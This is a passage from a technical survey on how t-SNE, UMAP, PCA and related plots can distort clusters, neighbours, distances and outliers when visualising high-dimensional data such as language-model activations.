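Some comparisons between layers don't need shared coordinates. A researcher can ask whether two tokens are neighbours at both layers, or whether the points in one cluster at layer 10 are still together at layer 20. The plots may suggest an answer, which the researcher can check against neighbour lists from the full space.

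### Aligned and parametric versions

Fitting the plots together is one way to give them shared coordinates. AlignedUMAP, part of the UMAP software from McInnes and colleagues, takes several datasets and a list of which points correspond, such as the same token at successive layers. It adds a penalty to the loss when corresponding points are far apart in their plots. This removes arbitrary rotations and makes arbitrary swaps less likely, so a reader can follow a token from plot to plot.

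The penalty also makes the plots look more alike. A strong penalty can hide a real change in the representation, while a weak one can let arbitrary differences return. The analyst chooses its strength, so a smooth sequence of aligned plots isn't evidence that the network changed smoothly.

De Bodt and colleagues explain that some methods learn a function from the full space to the page, while others learn only the positions of the points they received. Standard t-SNE and UMAP learn only positions, while their parametric versions learn a function. Parametric UMAP, for example, trains a neural network to calculate a point's position on the page from its coordinates in the full space. The trained network can then place new points without moving the old ones.

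*PTOLEMY* (Wootton, Bromley and Setlur, 2026) uses parametric UMAP to map the steps of a data analysis. In the paper's example, an analyst adds a filter to one step, and the step's point shifts slightly but stays close to the unfiltered version. *PTOLEMY* uses the map only for display and calculates similarity in the full space.

To compare two checkpoints of the same model, one could train the function on activations from the earlier checkpoint and apply it to both. Any difference in a token's position would then come from a difference in its activation, not from a new fit. The size of the movement would still be hard to interpret, because the function stretches some regions and compresses others. The function also gives every vector a position, even one unlike its training data. If the later checkpoint represents the same information along different directions, the points may move a long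 way even though the distances between the activations haven't changed.

Two layers may also have different numbers of units, and a function trained on vectors of 768 numbers can't accept vectors of 1,024. Even if the layers have the same number of units, the same position in the vector may mean something different at each layer, so using the same function for both doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison.

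## What a visible cluster, or its absence, proves

The positive theorems about t-SNE show that if the data contain well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. They don't prove the converse, which readers usually assume when they see two separate groups of tokens in a plot and conclude that the activations form two groups too. The plot might also show clusters that are weak or absent in the data, just as a test that detects every case of a disease may also be positive for healthy people.

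### When clustered data give a clustered plot

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved a guarantee for early exaggeration, the first phase of t-SNE. They define clusters by affinities. Any two points i and j in the same cluster C must have

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 n |C|)

where n is the number of points in the dataset and |C| the number in the cluster. A point's affinities add up to 1/n on average. If a point divided that total evenly among the members of its cluster, each would get about 1/(n|C|), so the condition requires at least a tenth of an even share for every pair.

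The points must also start near the centre of the page, and the exaggeration factor α and the step size h must suit each other, for example α = n/10 and h = 1. Each cluster then shrinks exponentially on the page until its diameter is at most

c · h · (α Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the points outside i's cluster. The less affinity a cluster has to the rest of the data, the tighter it becomes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two clusters shrink to different places. Linderman and Steinerberger consider an overlap extremely unlikely with a random start, but they did not prove this.

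Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters stay apart, under conditions on the distances themselves. Each cluster needs a typical squared distance b, and a number γ sets how much the distances may vary:

- Every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- No two points in the cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ).
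- Two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b.

t-SNE's early exaggeration separates clusters with high probability if they are roughly round, with similar distances inside each one and larger distances between them, and none is much smaller than average. In the resulting plot, two points of the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it.

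For round Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the theorem requires the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. A typical point is √d from its own centre. In 2,000 dimensions these distances are 6.7 and 44.7, so the theorem covers clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. In an example from Arora and colleagues, t-SNE separated all ten Gaussian clusters whose centres were half a radius apart, while PCA and a random projection merged them into one mass.

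They also prove a partial result for two Gaussian clusters with the same centre, one 1.5 to 10 times as wide as the other. Early exaggeration gathers most of the inner cluster into a visible group, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the outer one.

Both guarantees use unusual settings. The exaggeration factor α grows with the number of points n, so α = n/10 would be 7,000 for 70,000 points, whereas most software uses 12. Linderman and Steinerberger noticed that t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering at these settings, and *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) reports that Cai and Ma have since proved this link. Linderman and Steinerberger point out that if the two methods find the same groups, the agreement may be weak confirmation, because both may be doing nearly the same calculation.

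The guarantees also cover only the early exaggeration phase, after which t-SNE usually runs for hundreds more steps. In experiments with points on a sphere, Li and Mossel found that the plot changed significantly during those steps. They also studied the plot with the lowest possible loss. For equidistant points, that plot puts every point on the same spot. For large random samples from a high-dimensional sphere, they proved that it squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny ball.

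Removing a thin band around the sphere's equator leaves two caps, and Li and Mossel expect Arora and colleagues' result to apply to them. Their experiments mostly suggest that t-SNE separates the caps, but inside each cap places most points beside points that were not close to them on the sphere. The theorem about the tiny ball assumes one fixed bandwidth for all points. Ordinary t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 would narrow the bandwidths until a few neighbours had more weight than the rest for each point, so the theorem doesn't describe a typical plot. It does show that a plot can have the lowest loss and still be uninformative.

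### Clusters that t-SNE hides

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked how often real data meet the conditions of the two guarantees. The table gives their results for four datasets at a perplexity of 30. Shuttle contains spacecraft sensor readings, IJCNN contains readings from ten engines, and Tomoradar contains radar profiles of forests.

| Dataset | Same-cluster pairs with too little affinity (Linderman and Steinerberger) | Pairs from different clusters that are too close (Arora and colleagues) | Does t-SNE show the main clusters? |
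|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.2% | at least 98.7% | Yes |
| Shuttle | 89.9% | at least 95.9% | No |
| IJCNN | 82.6% | at least 98.1% | No |
| Tomoradar | 90.6% | at least 99.9% | No |

t-SNE separates the handwritten digits of MNIST well, one of its best-known successes, even though they violate both conditions. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and neither theorem explains this result.

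The percentages are high partly because the conditions are strict. In Arora and colleagues' conditions, b has to be large enough for even the most unusual point in a cluster, so one odd image can raise the required b for thousands of others. The affinity condition is even harder to meet in software that keeps only each point's 90 nearest neighbours, because any cluster of more than 181 points must then contain pairs with zero affinity.

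Yang and colleagues also found that t-SNE can fail to show clusters that are present in its affinities, which is more worrying for readers of plots. They collected five datasets, including the last three in the table, whose affinities clearly contain clusters. Sorting each affinity matrix by cluster puts the high values in blocks along the diagonal. They then ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. Shuttle, IJCNN and Tomoradar each appeared as a single diamond full of small clumps. A million cells from a biology experiment looked like a ball, and 11 million simulated particle collisions looked like a hairball.

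Changing t-SNE's settings didn't reveal the clusters. For the three smaller datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and several shapes for the tail of the curve that sets affinities between points in the plot. They also tried two better optimisers, which usually reached a lower loss but still didn't reveal the clusters. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, yet its plots had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own plots. The problem is therefore the loss itself, at least for these datasets, and a researcher who picks the run with the lowest loss may be picking the one that shows the clusters least clearly.

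When an expected cluster is missing, it helps to know at which stage it was lost. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose two measures that use the affinities and a set of labels, and don't require a plot. Precision is the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of points with the same label that the point is linked to. If the affinities don't reflect the labels, an arrangement based on them can't be expected to either. If they do and the plot still shows no clusters, the clusters were lost when the points were arranged on the page, as in Yang and colleagues' examples.

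A large class can form a cluster even when recall is low. MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit, and at a perplexity of 30 an image is linked to at most 180 others on average, so average recall can't exceed about 2.6%. The digits still form clusters because chains of links connect images of the same digit that aren't linked directly.

### The same plot from much weaker clusters

To compare a cluster in the plot with the same cluster in the full space, we need a measure of separation. The silhouette score is a common one. For a point i, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

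s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a clustering is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the clusters are far apart compared with their width, a score near 0 that there is little separation, and a negative score that they overlap. One can calculate it from distances in the full space or on the page, and the results can differ greatly.

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot can show strongly separated clusters however weakly they are separated in the data. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score but exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. For example, a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.0005. They proved similar results for two other measures of separation.

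The proof uses shift invariance. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04 but leaves the plot the same.

Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset, 2,638 human blood cells described by 50 numbers each. They shrank all the squared distances until the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to each, and used classical MDS to find points with the resulting distances. If ε were 0.01, every distance would be between 1 and 1.005. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated.

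The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. Conclusions from the plot about which cells are neighbours would be as accurate for the impostor as for the original. Only conclusions about how far apart the groups are would be wrong.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Linderman and Steinerberger, who state that the number of separate clusters in the plot is a lower bound on the number in the data. They define clusters by patterns of affinity, and the impostor dataset has the same affinities as the original, so it is equally clustered by their definition.

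If every dataset has a nearly equidistant impostor, then nearly equidistant datasets can produce any plot t-SNE can produce. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and obtained completely different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. They chose each change to produce a particular picture, so the demonstration doesn't show that random noise would usually create clusters. But when high-dimensional data are close to equidistant, differences too small to notice in a table of distances can determine the whole plot.

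Their theorems don't cover UMAP, which is only approximately insensitive to such shifts. In their experiments, UMAP gave the blood cells and the impostor similar clusters in different positions, and it was as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 nearly equidistant points.

### When a weak cluster is real

A cluster in an impostor's plot may be real, because groups with a low silhouette score can still be easy to tell apart. Take two Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions and centres 20 apart, which is 20 standard deviations. The squared distance between two points averages 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 within a cluster and 4,000 + 20² = 4,400 between clusters. The typical distances are therefore 63.2 and 66.3, and the silhouette score is about 0.05.

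Projecting every point onto the line through the two centres turns each cluster into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two peaks are 20 apart. The silhouette score on that line is about 0.94. A cut halfway between the peaks is 10 standard deviations from each, so it would misclassify about one point in 10²³. A linear classifier works by choosing a line and a cut, so it would separate the clusters almost perfectly.

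The full-space score is so low because the other 1,999 directions add about the same amount to every distance. t-SNE ignores most of that amount, and Bergam and colleagues accept that this shift invariance may help filter out such noise. However, the example doesn't meet Arora and colleagues' conditions. A rough calculation suggests that, for 400 points, the centres would have to be about 80 apart.

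The clusters in the blood-cell impostor are also weak but still present. Giving each cell its own extra axis is enough to add a constant to the squared distances, so the original coordinates can stay, scaled down. Everything that distinguished the cell types is still there, along with a lot of distance unrelated to them.

So whether it is fair to call a cluster "false" depends on what someone claims about it. If a researcher writes that a model keeps legal and medical text far apart, a silhouette score of 0.05 counts against the claim. If the researcher claims that the activations contain the distinction, the score is nearly irrelevant, and a classifier is a better test. The next layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums of the units, so it can use a direction like the line in the example, however small the relative difference in distance.

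The classifier has to succeed on points it wasn't trained on, because in 2,000 dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate up to 2,001 training points perfectly, even if their labels are random. The plot also can't show whether the remaining directions contain noise or information about something else, such as a token's position in the sentence, because t-SNE would discount both in the same way.

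### One point that hides two clusters

Shift invariance helps t-SNE find weak clusters in high-dimensional data, but a single added point can hide them. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the 400, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. A PCA plot still showed them, with the extra point in between. The result was similar with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

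In the earlier example, with centres 20 apart, a point is about 63 from the others in its own cluster and 66 from those in the other cluster, but only about 46 from the mean. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point, which makes it an extreme hub.

At a perplexity of 30, by a rough calculation, 40 to 50% of each point's affinity goes to the added point. That leaves less for the other points in its cluster, and both clusters are now strongly linked to the same point. In a talk on the paper, Bergam and colleagues describe this hub as gluing the clusters together.

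They also proved an extreme case for a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts. In the first of two datasets, all points are equidistant, so any grouping has a silhouette score of 0. In the second, points are 1 apart within two clusters and √3 apart between them, for a score of 0.42. The mean of the second dataset is slightly less than 1 from every point, so once added to the data, it is every other point's nearest neighbour. With their means added, the two datasets have identical t-SNE affinities, so a plot can't show which one had clusters. The experiments suggest that the problem persists at the higher perplexities used in practice.

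In a test closer to interpretability work, Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 points, about 10%, each halfway between the centre of a large group of articles and an average involving ten random articles. This halved the plot's silhouette score. The score counts only the original articles, whose vectors had not changed, so the topics were as separate in the data as before.

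A single added point affected UMAP less. Adding several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably, and the effect varied from case to case.

Bergam and colleagues placed these points deliberately, but hubs also occur naturally, as Nielsen and colleagues found in the internal vectors of language models. Whether natural hubs hide clusters in the same way is an open question. A researcher who sees no clusters in a plot could look for points with an unusually high k-occurrence, remove them and replot the rest.

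### Islands in continuous data

A plot can show clusters where the data have none, not even weak ones. For example, t-SNE can break up data that vary continuously. Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. From a random start, parts of the line became entangled during early exaggeration, and the later steps couldn't untangle them. With a far larger exaggeration factor, t-SNE recovered the line. The same change helped with the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, although early exaggeration reduced the sheet to a line with its points in the correct order.

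Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, look for the cause in the loss. They study data with a continuous symmetry, such as a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation and so has no natural place to divide it. If the initial plot is arranged so that rotating the cloud by a third of a turn has the same effect as rotating the page by a third of a turn, gradient descent preserves this relationship at every step. Different symmetries lead to different arrangements, and Haridas and Murray obtain infinitely many in which the gradient is zero. Many of these contain false clusters or separate regions that are connected in the data.

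The full result depends on two unproved conjectures. An arrangement with zero gradient may be a saddle point, which gradient descent can leave after a small disturbance, so the theorem doesn't show how often t-SNE ends up with a broken plot. It does suggest that such breaks come from the loss and not just from a flaw in some software.

A tear looks the same in the plot as the gap between the two weak clusters in the Gaussian example, but you can tell them apart by checking neighbours in the full space. Points on opposite sides of a tear are still near neighbours there, whereas the two Gaussian clusters have few neighbours in common.

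### How far away an outlier can look

A single remote point is in a sense the smallest possible cluster, and t-SNE limits how remote it can look. To measure remoteness, Bergam and colleagues find the widest empty strip that separates the point from all the others. They divide the strip's width by the diameter of the other points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1, and call the result α. It is 0 for a point surrounded by the rest and grows as the point moves away.

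α has no upper limit in the full space, but in a finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. If a point went beyond that limit, its total affinity in the plot would fall below the minimum total that t-SNE gives every point, and attraction would pull it back in.

The bound alone is not a serious restriction, because a point more than three diameters away would still look very remote. But in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, t-SNE plots seldom had an α above 0.2, and they sometimes placed outliers among the other points. One experiment used 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. In the full space, a boundary could separate each fraudulent record from the normal ones. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the normal ones.

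Groups of outliers can disappear too. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant points to the news articles, t-SNE absorbed them without disturbing the five topics. UMAP also hides distant outliers, but it tends to place them deep inside clusters, which could make the topics in the news data less distinct. t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge.

A user study by Xia and colleagues nevertheless found that t-SNE and UMAP work well for outlier detection, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend plots for quality control because suspicious points stand out at once. This is compatible with the bound, which limits only how far an outlier appears from the other points. A point with an α of 0.2 is separated from the others by a fifth of their diameter, which is easy to spot. People can also notice a point whose colour differs from those around it, even if α is 0.

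Whether a plot reveals an outlier also depends on the kind of outlier. A point slightly outside its group may keep a visible gap, and a set of unusual points that resemble one another may form a small island. Scattered points far from everything, including each other, are more likely to be drawn inside the main clusters, and these may matter most when looking for fraud or corrupted data. Two outliers that look equally remote in the plot may also differ a thousandfold in how remote they are in the full space, so a plot can't reliably rank them.

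## How much each method keeps on real data

The theorems establish what a plot can lose, but how much a plot of real data does lose has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on the measure. Usually, t-SNE does best when the measure counts preserved neighbours, and PCA or MDS does best when it correlates distances in the plot with distances in the original data.

### Ways to score a plot

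For a point i, let Nᵢ be its k nearest neighbours in the full space and Pᵢ its k nearest neighbours in the plot. The average share of neighbours that the plot keeps is

Q(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / k

where |Nᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| is the number of points on both lists. A perfect plot scores 1, and a random arrangement scores about k/(n − 1). Q treats every mistake alike. With k = 10, a false neighbour that is really the 11th closest point lowers the score as much as one from the other end of the dataset.

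Trustworthiness, a measure from Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski, gives larger mistakes more weight:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

For each i, the second sum runs over the false neighbours j, which are in Pᵢ but not in Nᵢ, and r(i,j) is j's rank by distance from i in the full space. Venna and Kaski's companion measure, continuity, applies the same formula to the true neighbours missing from Pᵢ, using ranks from the plot.

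Both measures can give very high scores to plots with few correct neighbours. Suppose a plot shows 10,000 points and k is 10. If every neighbour in the plot is false, but these neighbours rank 110th on average in the full space, Q is 0 and trustworthiness is 0.99. A random arrangement has a trustworthiness of about 0.5.

Becht and colleagues compared UMAP with t-SNE by correlating distances in the full space with distances in the plot. This correlation mostly reflects pairs that are far apart, because among 10,000 points, at most 0.2% of pairs consist of a point and one of its ten nearest neighbours. The correlation also doesn't change when a constant is added to all the distances. If three points are 10.05, 10.44 and 10.44 apart and a plot draws them 1, 3 and 3 apart, the correlation is 1, even though the plot has turned a 4% difference into a factor of three.

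Stress compares the distances themselves. If δᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the full space and dᵢⱼ their distance in the plot, a common version is

stress = √( Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ δᵢⱼ² )

Lower stress is better, but stress depends on the plot's scale. A plot that reproduces the data perfectly at twice the original size has a stress of 1, and so does a plot that puts every point on the same spot. The stress of a t-SNE or UMAP plot is therefore meaningful only after the plot is rescaled.

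None of these scores has a threshold for a good enough plot. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ask "what does a stress of 0.2 mean?" and point out that nobody knows whether the k in trustworthiness should match the perplexity. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that the best possible score for a dataset is usually unknown. A low score may come from a poor plot or from data that no flat plot could represent well. The scores are also averages, so a plot with a decent score may be accurate in one region and scrambled in another.

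### Six methods on four datasets

De Bodt and colleagues scored PCA, MDS, t-SNE, UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, mostly with default settings. PHATE computes distances from random walks between neighbours and then draws them with MDS. The datasets were 23,800 cells from mouse cortex, 20,300 cells from brain organoids (lab-grown brain tissue) of different ages, 3,450 human genomes, and the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs encoded by a language model.

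In addition to correlation, they used σ-distortion, which is the variance of the ratio of plotted to true distance across all pairs of points, after dividing each ratio by the average ratio. It is 0 when every plotted distance is the same multiple of the true distance.

| Dataset | Measure | PCA | MDS | Laplacian eigenmaps | PHATE | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | Share of 10 neighbours kept | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
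| Mouse cortex | Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mouse cortex | σ-distortion (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Brain organoids | Share of 10 neighbours kept | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Brain organoids | Distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Brain organoids | σ-distortion (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
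| Human genomes | Share of 10 neighbours kept | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Human genomes | Distance correlation | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Human genomes | σ-distortion (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Share of 10 neighbours kept | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Distance correlation | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
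| Wikipedia paragraphs | σ-distortion (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours on every dataset, but always fewer than half. It also led on a summary score that covers neighbourhoods of all sizes, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of k = 10.

Of the four datasets, the Wikipedia paragraphs are the most similar to a language model's activations. In the t-SNE plot, an average of 2.6 of the ten dots nearest to a paragraph were among its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. In the UMAP plot, the average was fewer than one. UMAP's score of 0.08 is still almost 4,000 times that of a random arrangement, and its clusters matched recognisable topics. The UMAP plot is therefore a reasonable guide to a paragraph's topic, but a poor one to which paragraphs are most like it.

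MDS had the best distance scores on the same data, even though its plot had no useful structure. The distances between paragraphs are nearly all the same, so a plot that reproduces them fairly well still shows a reader very little.

The two distance measures also rank PCA and t-SNE in opposite orders. On all four datasets, PCA has a higher correlation, but t-SNE has a lower σ-distortion. One likely reason is that PCA can put two points almost on top of each other if they differ mainly along directions that it discards. The ratio of their plotted distance to their original distance is then nearly zero, which σ-distortion penalises.

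But σ-distortion also depends on the overall shape of the plot. If all distances in the full space were equal, points scattered evenly at random over a disc would score 0.22, and points from a round Gaussian cloud would score 0.27. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE scored 0.22 and PCA 0.28, so the difference in scores may have little to do with the content of the paragraphs.

None of these measures captures how well a plot shows gradual change. The organoid cells change gradually as the organoids grow, and the first coordinate of the Laplacian eigenmaps plot followed this development. t-SNE and UMAP broke the same cells into clusters and didn't show the progression. A researcher interested in development would learn more from Laplacian eigenmaps than from t-SNE, even though Laplacian eigenmaps kept 7% of neighbours and t-SNE kept 38%.

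For both sets of cells, de Bodt and colleagues treated the first 50 principal components as the full space. These components held 62.6% of the variance of the selected genes for the mouse cortex and 60.2% for the organoids, so the scores don't account for what PCA had already removed. The researchers did not reduce the genomes or the paragraphs this way, which may be one reason the methods kept fewer neighbours in those datasets.

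### The argument over single-cell plots

Biologists who study single cells have argued for years about whether plots with scores like these are worth making. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene measurements, using the Jaccard distance, 1 − |N ∩ P| / |N ∪ P|, where N and P are the two sets of neighbours. The average distance was above 0.7 across datasets. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same, rather than 9, because |N ∪ P| grows as the overlap shrinks. Part of the loss occurs before t-SNE or UMAP runs, because the usual reduction to 50 principal components changed the neighbours about as much. Between the plots and those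 50 components, the average distance was still above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than about 10 shared neighbours out of 30.

The plots also preserved larger-scale distances poorly. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by average distance, and the rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene measurements. They also picked groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far apart, with small distances in some groups and large distances in others. In a UMAP plot, the tight groups looked as scattered as the wide ones. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within these groups grew between 4-fold and 200-fold.

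*scBubbletree* (2024), which presents another way to display cells, describes a similar problem in plots of 1.3 million mouse brain cells. Pairs of cells at any given distance in the t-SNE or UMAP plot were separated by widely varying distances in a space of 20 principal components.

Chari and Pachter also found a case in which these errors could lead to a wrong decision. Biologists often use software to merge data on cells from different experiments, and judge the result by how well the cells mix in a plot. Two such programs, MNN and Scanorama, mixed one pair of datasets about equally well in the merged data. But in the UMAP plots, the cells looked well mixed after MNN and separate after Scanorama, so a researcher who relied on the plots would have preferred MNN for no good reason.

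For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells inside any chosen outline while preserving the distances between cells as well as it could. They scored its elephant-shaped plots on how well the plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. These plots did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better. Chari and Pachter inferred that the shapes in ordinary t-SNE and UMAP plots are equally arbitrary.

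Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the inference. Both scores concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve, so they added measures of how well the plots preserve neighbours and cell types. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of all three datasets, a cell's ten nearest neighbours predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of the original neighbours, while the elephant and PCA kept less than 5%.

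This refutes the claim that a UMAP plot is no more faithful to the data than an elephant-shaped plot. It doesn't contradict Chari and Pachter's neighbour counts, since no method in the reply kept 40% of neighbours. Lause and colleagues explain that both results can be true because most of a cell's neighbours in the plot aren't its nearest neighbours in the full space, but they tend to be close to it there and to have the same type.

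The two papers disagree about how much a plot degrades information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's type or experimental condition from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that predictions from ten neighbours in the plot were at least as good as predictions from ten neighbours in the gene measurements. The datasets, numbers of neighbours and baselines all differed, so both results may be correct.

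Another of their measures, the silhouette score, is weaker evidence. The cell types scored much higher in t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene measurements, and Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that the original distances suffer from high dimensionality. That may be so, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can give a perfect silhouette score to clusters that are barely separated in the original data, so a high score in the plot doesn't show that the cell types are far apart in the gene measurements.

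The labels are also a problem. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same nearest-neighbour graph to cluster the cells and to draw the plot, so agreement between the clusters and the plot is not independent confirmation. The cell types in Lause and colleagues' reply also came from clustering, so they simulated a dataset with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP could separate them.

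Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, so the findings about mixing and the order of cell types remain unanswered. Both sides agree that nobody should take measurements from a plot, but they disagree about using plots for exploration. Chari and Pachter argue that users can't tell which features of a plot come from the method and which from the data, and will tend to keep the plot that fits their expectations. Lause and colleagues recommend using plots to form hypotheses and checking each one in the full space. Their evidence supports this for hypotheses about groups, but gives little reason to expect good hypotheses about distances or mixing.

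Kobak also helped lead the review by de Bodt and colleagues, so its support for exploratory plots isn't an independent second opinion. Sankaran and colleagues still described the methods as controversial in 2026.

### Methods that aim for a better balance

Several newer methods try to preserve large-scale structure as well as neighbours. TriMap, by Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth, tries to satisfy comparisons such as "i is closer to j than to k", some of which involve distant points. PaCMAP, by Yingfan Wang and colleagues, also attracts pairs at moderate distances early in the run to set the overall layout, then concentrates on nearest neighbours. UMATO, by Hyeon Jeon and colleagues, first arranges a small set of well-connected points, then fits the others around them.

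There is stronger evidence that alternatives to t-SNE and UMAP are needed than that they work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, found that t-SNE and UMAP broke a three-dimensional mammoth skeleton into false clusters and produced plots that hardly resembled it. But several of these researchers also developed PaCMAP, and Coenen and Pearce had recovered much of the mammoth's shape by giving UMAP more neighbours. A three-dimensional skeleton is also a poor substitute for 768-dimensional language-model vectors. De Bodt and colleagues mention TriMap and PaCMAP but left both out of their benchmark, so it doesn't show whether either improves on t-SNE for such vectors. They suggest that a multiscale version of t-SNE, which uses neighbourhoods of several sizes, could partly restore the lost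 arrangement of cell families in the mouse cortex.

Fischer and Ma (2024), in *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces*, question whether one has to choose between preserving neighbours and preserving large-scale structure. Their method, MERCAT, places points on a sphere and, for any three points i, j and k, tries to keep the angle at i between the directions to j and k the same as in the full space. An angle doesn't depend on the size of the triangle, so large and small structures count equally. They report good results at all scales in their own experiments.

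But preserving angles is subject to the same limits as preserving distances. The angles of a triangle determine the proportions of its sides, so a flat plot with every angle right would also have every distance right, up to a common scale. For example, points that are all the same distance apart form only 60° angles, and a plane can hold at most three such points. Noise in high dimensions also makes angles unreliable, so MERCAT first reduces the data with PCA.

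Another approach is to show readers where a plot is distorted. Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023), in *Geometric Autoencoders*, use one network to place points on the page and a second, the decoder, to reconstruct the original points from those positions. In a test with points on the Earth's land surface, the ordinary version of this method drew North and South America each larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. Its reconstructions were still accurate because the decoder had learned to shrink the Americas again. Nazari and colleagues added a penalty for uneven stretching, which made the relative sizes of the continents much more accurate but doubled the reconstruction error. They also colour the plot by how much the decoder stretches each region, so readers can see which areas are too large or too small.

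### Overlaps and arches in PCA and MDS plots

PCA is easier to interpret than t-SNE because it is a linear projection, but it can also mislead, because groups that overlap in a PCA plot may be far apart in the full space. On the same globe data, PCA put Eurasia on top of Australia, since flattening a sphere lays its near and far sides over each other. In de Bodt and colleagues' PCA plot of human genomes, some populations overlapped in the first two components but separated along the third.

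MDS and PCA also tend to bend straight lines. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyzes how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted in 669 roll calls in 2005. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Small values of d are the most meaningful, so Diaconis and colleagues replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off for large values. In three dimensions, MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

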